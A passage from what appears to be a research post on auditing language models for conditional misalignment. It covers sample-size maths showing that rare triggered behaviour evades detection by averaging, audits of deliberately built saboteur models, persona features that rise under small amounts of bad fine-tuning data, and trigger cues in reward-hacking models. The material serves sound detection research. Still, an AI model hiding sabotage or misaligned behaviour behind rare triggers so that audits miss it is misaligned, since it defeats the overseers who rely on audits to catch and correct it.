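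$$n = \frac{18}{\delta^2}$$

conversations per model. A shift of 0.1 is far too small to identify any single conversation, but 1,800 conversations from each model are enough to detect it.

This works because the persona affects every conversation. If a condition instead raises the score by 3.5, which is 35 times the effect in the previous example, but only in 1 conversation in 10,000, the average rises by just 0.00035. The same formula then requires about 147 million conversations from each model, so the effect is almost impossible to detect by averaging.

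Auditors can do better than this by choosing prompts that are likely to meet the condition, but they need some idea of what the condition is. If each of the 44 prompts in OpenAI's evaluation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting it, the chance that at least one did would be about 0.4%. Looking for the highest score instead of the average also has limits. Among 10,000 ordinary conversations with normally distributed scores, the highest is typically almost 4 standard deviations above the mean, so one conversation shifted by 3.5 standard deviations might not stand out.

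A difference in averages can also be real but harmless, because any fine-tuning changes some features. More data makes such a difference more certain but no more suspicious. In the audit of the Claude saboteurs, even the two harmless versions scored higher for misalignment than the Claude model Anthropic had released. Comparing each version with the released model would have flagged all three saboteurs, but probably the harmless versions as well. Control models like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would also help here.

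### When a persona feature rises before the behavior

Averages might still give a clue to some conditional behaviors. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen when 5% of the training data was bad, even though the evaluation measured 0% misalignment. These models may have been conditionally misaligned, and the evaluation may have lacked the right cues, but nobody has tested this explanation.

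Dubiński and colleagues provide some indirect support. A model they trained on data containing only 5% insecure code could still give misaligned answers when asked to format its answers as Python strings. A model can therefore learn a conditional persona from the same small proportion of bad data that raised the feature in OpenAI's models.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, so the presence of code predicted the bad answers. In OpenAI's health data, however, right and wrong answers followed the same kind of question, which gave the model much less opportunity to learn a cue. The feature also rose on prompts without any cue, where it should have stayed low if a gate kept the persona switched off. The inference therefore requires a gate that lets through enough of the persona to raise the feature but not enough to change the answers that the evaluation counts.

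A simpler explanation is that the persona became slightly stronger everywhere but had not yet reached the level at which the grader counts an answer as misaligned. OpenAI's reward-hacking model is a better candidate for conditional misalignment. It also had a raised feature and a misalignment score of 0%, but all its bad training examples were coding tests, which could serve as a cue.

Researchers could test both explanations by asking these models the same questions twice, once plainly and once in a form that resembles their training data. If the feature and the misalignment both rose sharply when the questions resembled the training data, that would support conditional misalignment. If the feature stayed at the same moderate level and the answers remained harmless, a weak persona that is always present would be more likely. Researchers would also need to test the original model and a version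 trained only on good answers, since questions in that form might raise the feature in any model.
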